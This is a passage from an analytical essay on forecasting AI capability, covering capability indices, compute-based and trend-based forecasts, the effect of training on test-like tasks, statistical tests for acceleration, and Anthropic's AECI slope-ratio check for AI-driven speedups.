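The time horizon doesn't settle the matter, although hours are a natural unit. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that upgrade would be a larger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined, which Lewis finds implausible. On a logarithmic scale, the upgrade is about 1.3 doublings, or six or seven ECI points by Epoch AI's rule. The straight-line relationship between the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon shows only that the two scales match, and both could distort capability in the same way.

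Task lengths also depend on who does the tasks. On tasks taken from code they maintain, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people METR normally times. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task becomes harder for that person. If so, exponential growth in the time horizon could correspond to steady growth in ability.

Epoch AI's claim does have some support within its statistical model, where equal steps multiply the odds of success on any one benchmark by the same amount. With a slope of 0.2, ten points multiply the odds by e^2, or about 7.4, whether an AI model starts at 100 or 140. The multiplier differs between benchmarks with different slopes. Ho and colleagues also found that capability rises roughly in a straight line over time, even though the fit doesn't use release dates. This makes the scale convenient for forecasting, but it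 doesn't prove that the underlying progress was steady, because a suitable choice of scale can make any rising trend straight.

Lewis himself accepts that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in an absurd alternative such as the ECI raised to the power of 250. People can also tell when one difference is much larger than another without a formal scale. So a 20-point gain is good evidence of more progress than a two-point gain in the same part of the scale. It takes much more trust in the curve to say that a 14-point gain at the top is twice as much progress as a seven-point gain lower down.

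Many practical uses don't depend on this dispute. If we stretch the scale unevenly and adjust the curves to match, the models' ranking, their expected scores and the date when each passed a human reference group all stay the same. Predicted time horizons also stay the same if we adjust the formula that produces them. But extending a straight-line trend in past capability gives different forecasts on different scales.

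In the example above, an ordinary least-squares line through all five years predicts 166 for year 6 on the original scale and 151 on the compressed one. A harder benchmark might have a difficulty of 172 and a slope of 0.1 on the original scale, or 151 and 0.2 on the compressed one. The expected score on that benchmark is 35% under the first forecast and 50% under the second. A forecaster has to choose a scale, but can test the choice by checking which scale's straight-line forecasts better predict the scores of later models.

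## Forecasting from training compute

A forecaster who has chosen a capability scale still needs something to forecast from. One candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, because developers plan it in advance. For a language model it is roughly

F ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta's Llama 2 7B has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so F is about 8.4 × 10^22 operations. Below, one unit of compute is 10^21 operations, so this model used about 84 units.

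Models trained with more compute generally score higher. Epoch AI's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance* covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures and found that overall performance follows a fairly smooth S-curve as compute increases. In backtests, compute predicted overall performance moderately well. But data collected in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) show that models trained with similar compute can perform very differently.

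| Model | Parameters | Training compute (units) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 23 | 58% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 4 billion | 58 | 57% |
| OPT-66B | 66 billion | 71 | 27% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 84 | 44% |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 387 | 31% |

BLOOM used 17 times as much compute as Phi-2 but scored only slightly better than guessing. One response is to fit a separate curve to each model family, meaning models of different sizes that share a training recipe. But most families have only three to five models, too few for a reliable curve.

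### From compute to capability to a task

Ruan and colleagues used a measure of capability to link compute to performance on the task they wanted to predict. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and the programming test HumanEval. Less than 1% of the scores were missing. They used only base models, which haven't had extra training to follow instructions.

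A principal component analysis then reduced the eight scores to three numbers per model. The first component was an overall average and explained nearly 80% of the variance. The second emphasized mathematics and programming, and the third mostly programming. Together, the three explained about 97% of the variance.

Within each family, the first component rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. The other two followed similar but looser lines. For a model in family f, with S standing for the three components, the two links in the chain are

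S ≈ θ_f log F + ν_f

score on the task ≈ σ(β · S + α).

Each model family has its own slope θ_f and starting level ν_f, which together describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability. The weights β and the constant α depend only on the task, so a forecaster can fit the S-curve for a new task to models from every family at once.

To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues converted capability into the compute that an equally capable Llama 2 model would have needed. Their equation for unscrambling words is

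logit of the score = 2.00 × log₁₀(Llama 2 equivalent) − 6.11.

Llama 2 7B, trained with 84 units of compute, has an expected score of 9%, and Llama 2 70B, trained with 840, has an expected score of 43%. A model from a more efficient family might use only 60 units but be as capable as a Llama 2 model trained with 300. Its predicted score would be 7% based on its actual compute and 24% based on its Llama 2 equivalent.

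### How well weak models predicted strong ones

For most tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. The largest Llama 3 model among those 30 was trained with 75 times as much compute as Llama 2 7B.

| Task | Held-out models | Prediction from three components | Prediction from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
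| Unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian | more than 84 units | accurate | much larger errors |
| Three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication | more than 21 units | accurate | much larger errors |
| GSM8K, with and without step-by-step reasoning | more than 84 units | accurate | less reliable |
| BIG-Bench Hard, with and without step-by-step reasoning | more than 84 units | accurate | reasonable |
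| AgentBench and AgentBoard, tests of multi-step tasks | top 10% by score | accurate | impossible without published compute |

The first two rows contain tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent". Many of the weaker models scored near chance on them, yet the curves fitted to those models often predicted where scores would start to rise steeply. The held-out group was tiny on the agent tests (GPT-4 and Claude 2 models on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard), so success there is weaker evidence.

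Some predictions were less accurate. On a task of writing words in phonetic symbols, the curve captured the rise but not its exact shape. When Ruan and colleagues held out the top 20% of models on AgentBench, their predictions were somewhat too low.

They also published their equations in May 2024 and checked them against 20 models released over the next four months, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions were reasonably accurate, and more accurate than predictions from compute, though they were slightly off for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning. This is stronger evidence than the other tests because nobody could have adjusted the equations to fit models that didn't exist yet. But four months is a short time, and most of the new models came from familiar families.

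Ruan and colleagues predicted a strong model's score on a new task from that model's own scores on the standard benchmarks, which are available only after training. A developer knows the planned compute before training starts, which limits the comparison with compute. The results show that standard benchmarks predict other tasks well, but they are weaker evidence of how well anyone could have forecast GPT-4's performance a year before its release.

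The weights also show how much the method relies on correlations seen in earlier models. In the equation for three-digit subtraction, the largest weight is on XWinograd, a multilingual test of what pronouns refer to. A gain of five percentage points on XWinograd alone would raise a predicted subtraction score from 50% to 85%. This forecast would probably be wrong for a model trained on more languages but no more arithmetic.

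Ruan and colleagues compared fits with one to four components, and three gave the most consistent results across tasks. A single-number index like the ECI may therefore predict performance on specific tasks less accurately than their three components do.

### Forecasting a model before anyone trains it

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, predict the scores of a larger model that doesn't exist yet from a smaller one in the same family. They replace compute with its two ingredients, parameters s and training tokens t. The level of skill k for a model in family i is

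θ_ik = α_ik + β_k1 log s + β_k2 log t + β_k3 log s log t.

Each family has its own starting level α for each skill, but all families share the slopes β, which describe how skill grows with size and data. Testing one model from a new family is enough to estimate its α, because the other families already provide β. An S-curve converts the skill levels into predicted benchmark scores, as in the method above.

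In an invented example, the 8-billion-parameter model in a family has a skill of 0.2, and each tenfold increase in parameters adds 1.5 to skill. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens should reach 0.2 + 1.5 × log₁₀(70/8), or about 1.6. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, the expected score rises from 31% for the smaller model to 65% for the larger one.

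Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmarks with data from 30 families. They used only the smallest model from each test family to predict the scores of the larger ones. Sloth's average errors were often lower than those of equations based on compute, including one that gave each family its own starting level. Sloth also predicted the programming scores of two versions of Llama 3 70B that had been left out of the fit, with what they call decent accuracy.

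Separating size from data matters because very different models can have the same training compute. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens takes as much compute as a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. In Sloth's estimates, reasoning depends mainly on size, while knowledge depends strongly on both size and data, so the larger model should reason better. The names for these skills are subjective. Maia Polo and colleagues interpreted a third skill as following instructions, but that interpretation no longer held when they fitted four skills instead of three.

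The method can also predict how much a model gains from several attempts at a problem. If p is its chance of solving the problem in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Models with the same average score can gain different amounts. A model with a 50% chance on every problem would solve almost all of them within ten attempts, while a model that always solves half of them and never solves the rest would stay at 50%. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore predicted p for each problem in a mathematics test. They fitted the method to seven models and checked it on three larger ones, and the predicted curves were accurate.

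Sloth still usually needs at least one model from the target family, so it is of little use for predicting a developer's first model. Its most flexible version also learns the shape of the S-curve with a small neural network, which may be inaccurate far outside the data. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, based on 485 models and more than 1,000 fitted scaling laws, found that predictions are generally most accurate when they come from models close in size to the target. Including measurements taken partway through training runs also improved accuracy substantially. A developer should therefore be able to forecast more accurately than an outsider who has only final scores, because the developer has those measurements and can train a model just below the target size.

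### How much compute better algorithms save

With capability on one scale, researchers can also ask how much training compute developers save each year through better algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues use the equation

C = k log F + b,

where C is capability on their scale and log is the natural logarithm. The number k is the gain in capability each time compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The number b is the model's "algorithmic quality", because a model with a higher b reaches the same capability with less compute.

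They first estimated k from models with the same training recipe, so that compute was the main difference between them. Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units of capability.

They then calculated b for the frontier models, excluding any that had learned from a larger model's output, and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. If b rises by 0.297, capability stays the same when log F falls by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. Since e^1.77 is about 5.9, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

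The estimate varies greatly with the family that supplies k:

| Family | k | Yearly rise in b (95% interval) | Central estimate, e^(rise/k) | Range reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 28 | 7 to 50 |

For Llama 3.1, Ho and colleagues report about 20, and most of the difference from 28 comes from rounding k. The overall range of 1 to 50 runs from the bottom of the Llama 2 interval to the top of the Llama 3.1 interval. The low end, e^(0.05/0.20), is 1.3, which is almost no progress. The high end, e^(0.49/0.12), is 59 with the rounded figures.

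A small change in k has such a large effect because a lower k both increases the rise in b and reduces the number it is divided by, and the exponential then magnifies the result. Suppose capability rises by 0.6 units a year while log F rises by 1.75, which is nearly a sixfold increase in compute. If k is 0.20, compute accounts for 0.35 units and b for the other 0.25, so the saving is e^(0.25/0.20), or 3.5-fold. If k is 0.12, compute accounts for 0.21 units and b for 0.39, so the saving is e^(0.39/0.12), or 26-fold.

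Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 estimate but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate was ninefold a year, with a range of 3 to 40. They also assume that k is constant over time and across scales. If better algorithms make extra compute more useful, k rises, and the compute they save differs between small and large models.

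Capability forecasts are less uncertain than estimates of the compute saving. If compute only doubles each year, the yearly gain is 0.693k plus the rise in b. That is 0.40 units with the Llama 2 figures and 0.48 with the Llama 3.1 figures, even though their central estimates of the compute saving differ about sevenfold. An overestimate of one term partly cancels an underestimate of the other, as long as compute growth doesn't change much. If compute doesn't grow, the two forecasts are further apart, at 0.26 and 0.40.

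### Compute that the equation leaves out

A forecaster needs to know F to use any of these equations, but developers of leading closed models seldom publish it. Ruan and colleagues could find no compute figures for GPT-4 or Claude 2. They also list no number of training tokens for Mistral 7B, even though anyone can download that model. Forecasters can use outside estimates of F instead, but an error in log F directly causes an error in b.

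Distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one, also hides compute. The student benefits from the teacher's training, but F counts only the student's compute. If a student matches an ordinary model with ten times its compute, its b looks 0.39 units higher, which equals 1.3 years of algorithmic progress at the central rate. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models for this reason. The Phi models cause a similar problem because they learned partly from text written by other models. Ruan and colleagues think Phi stands out for efficiency because F leaves out the compute used to generate this text.

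Reasoning models also use a lot of compute when they answer, so the same trained model can have several scores, as Claude Fable 5.1 does at its different effort levels. One value of F can't predict them all. If a forecaster uses the highest score, b rises even though training hasn't become more efficient. A better equation would need a second term for compute at run time.

### Training on test-like tasks

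A model can also look efficient because its developer trained it on the kind of task in the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from training on leaked test questions. A model that has practiced thousands of multiple-choice questions may do better on MMLU without having seen any question from it. They don't consider this cheating, but it makes comparisons between models misleading.

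They split 56 base models into those trained before November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and those trained after. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then trained every model further on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the gap disappeared.

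Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, they gave the extra training to only some of the older models, and those models gained an advantage much like that of the newer ones. In the second, they changed the format of the questions. On HellaSwag and ARC, a science test, newer models had no clear advantage when a model's answer was the one it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, but they had a large advantage when the questions listed the options, as MMLU does. On MMLU, the newer models' advantage disappeared when the options weren't listed, so much of it came from skill with the format rather than knowledge.

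This is relevant to both compute methods above. Ruan and colleagues assume that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reply that training on test-like tasks may be the main source of that efficiency. After the extra training, the improvement in the best scores at each level of compute shrank to a sixth of its original size. This gives a good reason to think that part of the rise in b comes from test preparation, but it doesn't mean that the yearly compute saving should be divided by six, because the two studies measure different things over different periods.

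Some of the progress was a real reduction in the compute needed to run a model. Llama 3 8B nearly matched Llama 2 70B with about the same training compute and only a ninth of the parameters. It was hardly more efficient to train, but it took much less compute to run. Training on many word problems may also make a model better at word problems generally, which is a real skill. Its GSM8K score is then a fair guide to how it will do on similar problems, though still a poor one for unrelated problems.

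Giving all models the same extra training before testing can also make forecasts from compute more accurate. Among the older models, a linear fit of MMLU score against log compute had an R² of 0.63 before the extra training and 0.95 after training on 64,000 examples. The forecast then applies to the models with extra training, which may not be the versions people use. The method also requires suitable training data and the ability to train each model further, so outsiders can rarely apply it to closed models.

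Checking for copied questions is easier but doesn't solve this problem. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test tasks from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench. Such a search can find duplicates and close paraphrases, but a training set without any can still consist entirely of practice for the test.

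## Forecasting from the trend over time and detecting acceleration

A model's release date is public, unlike its training compute, so a forecaster can fit a line to capability over time and extend it. This takes less data than a forecast from compute. But the line doesn't include the causes of improvement, so the forecaster gets no warning from it when those causes change.

### From record-setting models to a forecast

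Most new models are small, cheap or behind competing models. A forecaster studying the frontier keeps only those that scored higher than every earlier model. The table applies this rule to some of the reasoning models in data that Epoch AI accessed on September 1, 2026.

| Release date | Model | ECI | Record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 17, 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | yes |
| February 24, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | no |
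| March 31, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | yes |
| April 16, 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | yes |
| May 22, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | no |
| June 10, 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | yes |
| July 9, 2025 | Grok 4 | 146.9 | no |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | yes |

Thirteen reasoning models set records between September 2024 and June 2026. The least-squares line through them is

ECI ≈ 137.3 + 14.2t,

where t is the number of years since September 12, 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. Epoch AI rounds the slope to 14 points a year. On January 1, 2027, t is 2.3, so the line predicts an ECI of 170.

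Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty by refitting the trend in 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the scatter of models around the trend line. This gives a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for a model that sets a record on that date. A forecaster can convert this interval into a range of benchmark scores. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.2, the expected score is 50%, with a range of 32% to 78%.

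This forecast assumes that the trend stays linear. The top score among non-reasoning models rose only 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Extending that trend to January 2027 gives a score of 147, 19 points below the bottom of the interval. The interval covers scatter around one trend, so a forecaster has to allow separately for a change in the trend.

### The forecast for October 2028

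In 2025, Ho and colleagues made a longer forecast by extending their rate of 0.55 units a year for record-setting models (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Adding 3.2 years of gains at this rate to GPT-5's 2.65 in August 2025 gives their forecast of about 4.4 units in October 2028. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is roughly four months of progress at the same rate.

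They write in the main text that the time horizon doubles about every five months at this rate, but in a footnote they give four. The footnote is right, because a doubling takes 0.19 units in their conversion formula, so 0.55 units a year means 2.9 doublings, or one every 4.1 months. A five-month doubling time matches the low end of their interval, 0.45 units a year. The high end, 0.67, gives 3.4 months.

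Ho and colleagues also forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These seem to be weeks of 168 hours, because the capability of 4.5 in their appendix converts to about 2,800 hours, which is 17 such weeks or 70 working weeks of 40 hours. Since METR measures how long people work on a task, the forecast describes well over a year of one person's work, rather than the four months that "17 weeks" suggests. The forecast is also sensitive to rounding, since a capability of 4.4 instead of 4.5 gives a horizon of 1,900 hours.

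The starting date matters more. In the table, one of Ho and colleagues' units equals 24 ECI points, as in the earlier conversions.

| Record-setting models in the fit | Gain a year | In ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, including models from before 2023 | 0.42 units | 10 |
| Ho and colleagues, since 2023 | 0.55 units | 13 |
| Ho and colleagues, since spring 2024 | 0.69 units | 17 |
| Epoch AI, April 2024 to December 2025 | | 15.5 |
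| Epoch AI, reasoning models, September 2024 to June 2026 | | 14 |

The first rate has a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.46, which barely overlaps the interval for the second. Neither interval includes the uncertainty about where to start. With the older models, Ho and colleagues get about 3.8 units for October 2028 instead of 4.5, and this 0.7-unit difference changes the predicted time horizon about 13-fold.

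They warn that slower growth in computing power could hold the trend back and that AI systems could speed it up by helping with AI research. The rates in the table suggest that the trend has already changed once. If it has, forecasters should extend only the part since the change.

### Looking for a bend

The usual test fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, chosen from many candidate dates to give the smallest squared errors. It then divides the slope after the breakpoint by the slope before it. Ho and colleagues found a break in spring 2024 in their real data, when the pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. Their rule required a ratio of 2, so the change fell just short of counting as an acceleration. Including the older models lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

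Epoch AI ran a similar test on 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. It tried 5,000 break dates and chose April 8, 2024, with scores rising 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, two measures that penalize extra parameters and for which lower values are better. The AIC fell from 48.8 to 43.6 and the BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. The odds in favor of the bent line are e^(5.2/2), or about 13 to 1, based on the AIC and about 6 to 1 based on the BIC. These odds are probably too generous, because both measures count the break date as one ordinary parameter, while choosing freely among 5,000 dates makes it easier to fit chance patterns.

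When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. This is fairly good evidence of an acceleration, but its size is uncertain, and the estimated ratio of 1.95 is too imprecise to show whether the true ratio is above or below the cutoff of 2. Epoch AI also didn't compare the bent line with a smoothly accelerating curve, which might fit just as well.

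The slope of 8.3 before the break is less certain than it looks, because a single steady rate fits that period poorly. In this data, the record rose from 104 to 119 between December 2021 and March 2022, but those scores come from old models with very wide error bars. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the record rose by only 1.5 points in 13 months.

The break also comes five months before the first reasoning model was released, which is odd if reasoning models caused the acceleration. The fit could explain the early date, because its two lines have to meet and so can't represent a sudden jump. In the September 2026 data, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, a gain that would have taken about nine months at the old rate. Extended backward, the two lines meet in February 2024. A joined fit therefore puts the break months too early when a jump and a faster trend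 arrive together.

An error in one date may have contributed to the apparent break. The breakpoint study's data list Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024. Epoch AI's later data list two versions, one from May at 127.2 and one from September at 132.7. The study's data probably paired the September version's score with the May date, which made the frontier appear to rise steeply just after the supposed break.

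### False alarms

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had accelerated. A typical simulation had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks that became steadily harder. Each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The researchers converted the models' capabilities into scores, fitted the index to the scores alone, and checked whether the two-line test detected the acceleration.

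With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of pace within two to three months if all models accelerated. Detection took about four times as long with four times the baseline noise as with half the baseline noise. It was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and an eightfold speedup took about as long to detect as a doubling.

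They then ran simulations without any acceleration. The test still detected acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. These false positives make the fast detection less impressive. The frontier may gain only two or three models in three months, and a test sensitive enough to detect acceleration from so few will also pick up random variation.

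Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, and that the test would detect a real doubling 90% of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm raises the probability of a doubling to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.9 × 0.38), or 21%. With the lowest false-alarm rate, 14%, the probability rises to 42%. An alarm is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, as Ho and colleagues also recommend.

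The real false-alarm rate could be higher than in the simulations, where every score followed the index's own equation. Real models have special strengths, and real benchmarks have faulty tasks. A forecaster who repeats the test after every release also has more chances of a false alarm. Ho and colleagues suggest using methods from sequential testing, a branch of statistics that sets stricter thresholds to allow for repeated checks.

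### Four metrics and eight curves

Another approach is to compare how well different curves predict results they weren't fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with four metrics.

| Metric | What it combines | Sign of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | many benchmarks, with results back to March 2022 | strong |
| METR's 50% time horizon | mostly software tasks, on a logarithmic scale | strong |
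| Mathematics index | single questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena | strong |
| WeirdML index | single attempts at unusual machine-learning problems | none |

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each metric. Here y is capability and t is time.

| Curve | Equation or description |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
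| Piecewise line | one line, or two if the BIC favors a break |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve using only data up to June 2024 and measured how far it missed the later results. It then added one observation, refitted all the curves and measured again, repeating this for each new observation. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their typical error over the next six months. It also checked whether dropping single observations, or blocks of 10% of the daily data, changed which curve performed best.

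Across the first three metrics, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each metric, so the study supports an acceleration but doesn't determine its shape. Long forecasts are therefore very uncertain, since one candidate curve grows at a steady rate after 2024 and another becomes infinite.

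A straight line predicted the WeirdML index best. Epoch AI suggests this is because of how developers have used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. This training works best where a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics and programming, and developers have concentrated on those fields. WeirdML also involves programming, but it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup developers haven't focused on. A simpler possible explanation is that the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

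"Three out of four" also overstates the agreement, because the mathematics index shares several benchmarks with the ECI and all the metrics cover many of the same models. None of the three metrics covers much work that is hard to check automatically, so the speedup may be smaller for such work. Nobody could have used the winning curve in June 2024, because it required knowing that reasoning models were coming, so the study is better evidence of what happened than of how well anyone could have forecast it.

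### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic uses a bend test to help decide whether AI is dramatically speeding up its own development. In its system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explains that the test is mainly meant to rule this out. If general capability isn't accelerating, AI probably isn't causing an acceleration, but if it is, someone has to find out why. The test could miss a speedup from AI that offsets a slowdown elsewhere, such as one caused by scarcer computing power, because the slope would stay the same.

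The measure is Anthropic's version of the ECI, called the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks link the internal and external data, so AECI and ECI scores aren't comparable. Anthropic kept only the best setting of each of its record-setting models and placed the breakpoint at each of the last three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The slopes, in AECI points a year, come from *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary of the card.

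| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The slopes before the break hardly differ. The ratio of 4.28 comes from a second line that runs through just two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, about two months apart. Its slope of 67.4 points a year means a gain of 11 points in that time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a commentary, is named for the more than eight months this gain would have taken at the earlier rate. But if Mythos Preview's score were three points too high, correcting it would lower the slope by 18 points a year and the ratio to about 3.1. If the models were six months apart, the same correction would lower the slope by only 6 points a year.

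An error of that size is plausible. Anthropic reports large error bars for Mythos Preview because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. It says the choice of benchmarks is the greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make the jump larger or smaller. The ratio stayed relatively stable when Anthropic removed families of benchmarks or groups of models. To address the main weakness of the 4.28, Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it is the last point on the chart.

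Anthropic accepts that its trend bent upward but gives four reasons why AI hadn't doubled the pace of progress:

- The people behind the gains it could identify said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI.
- The slope reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so any help came from earlier models.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power. Anthropic calculates that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that productivity gain.
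- Early reports of major discoveries by the model turned out to be smaller or different on closer inspection.

The first reason is the most direct, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish. The second concerns which model would be responsible, not whether AI caused the bend. The third depends on people's estimates of their own productivity and on an uncertain calculation. Together they make a human cause more likely, though readers have to take much of the evidence on trust.

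The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, didn't continue the steep line. According to its system card, it was about one point above the trend for models through Opus 4.6, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. That trend rises 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it. This estimate doesn't depend on a breakpoint. Opus 4.7 didn't affect the slope ratio because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so set no record.

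Anthropic kept the AECI section in its card for Claude Opus 4.8. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* found that the scale changed slightly with that card, so slopes from different cards aren't strictly comparable. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic again concluded that the model didn't cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

### How the analyst's choices can create a bend

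Keeping only record-setting models favors lucky scores, just as reporting the best of several test setups does. If index values have a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest-scoring of five equally good models will score 2.3 points too high on average. If a field grows from one leading developer to five within a year, this effect therefore adds about two months of apparent progress to the record. Each resampled index has its own lucky records, which may be why Epoch AI's interval for January 2027 extends 6.4 points above the line but only 3.7 below it.

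Small changes in the scores can also change which models are included. In the data for Epoch AI's breakpoint study, GPT-5.2 was two points behind Gemini 3 Pro, but in the September 2026 data it was slightly ahead. Repeating the analysis with other rules for choosing the data can show whether the conclusions depend on the rule. For the four-metric study, Epoch AI also tried two other rules. One used only the main numbered releases from three developers, and the other used the best score available on each day. Using the best daily score, with interpolation between records, keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The conclusions held under all the rules.

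Choosing benchmarks after seeing a model's results is harder to correct. Suppose an index consists of five coding tests and five others, weighted equally. The last upgrade gained nine points on both kinds, and the new one gains 14 on coding and four on the rest. Both upgrades average nine points, so there is no acceleration. If whoever maintains the index then adds five more coding tests with the same gains, because the new model's coding results are interesting, the last upgrade still averages nine but the new one averages 10.7, which looks like acceleration.

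The same model can be ahead of one trend and behind another. On an index of cybersecurity benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. On the general ECI, GPT-5.5 was 1.5 points below the trend, or about a month behind. Someone who picked the cybersecurity index after the release would report faster progress in cybersecurity as a general acceleration.

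Mixing scores from different fits can also make the trend appear to bend. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 in the September 2026 data, but Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.8*, which comes from a different edition of the data, lists 160. The difference equals two months of progress.

Anyone testing for acceleration should therefore choose the benchmarks, the rule for what counts as a record and the possible breakpoints before the new scores arrive. If the apparent acceleration depends on a single model, it is best to wait for the next record, because one point isn't enough to distinguish a one-time jump from a faster rate of progress.

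## Testing the measure against later results

A correct prediction is stronger evidence for a capability index when the data used to fit it contained less information about the result. The table lists five tests from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the index has to predict | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | scores that went into the fit | The equation can describe the table. |
| Hidden scores | single scores removed from the table | The index can fill gaps among known models and benchmarks. |
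| Hidden benchmark | scores on a benchmark that didn't enter the index | The index reflects more than the tests that define it. |
| Later models | results of models released after a cutoff date | The relationships last as the models change. |
| Outside outcome | something other than a test score, such as finished work | The index is informative about the use of AI. |

An index can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the claim that it "predicts performance" means little until we know which test it passed.

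### Leaving out scores and benchmarks

The weakest test gave an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. It is weak because Ho and colleagues calculated R² from the residuals of their fit, so each score had helped to set the capability, difficulty and slope used to predict it.

The fit has 253 free parameters for 1,324 scores. In an ordinary linear regression with that ratio, the expected squared error on new data is about 1.5 times the squared error on the fitted data. The two R² values would then fall to about 0.57 and 0.72. This correction is rough, because the index isn't a linear regression and its penalty on large estimates reduces overfitting. The cross-validation, which had a typical error of about 10 percentage points on hidden scores, is a better guide to error on new data.

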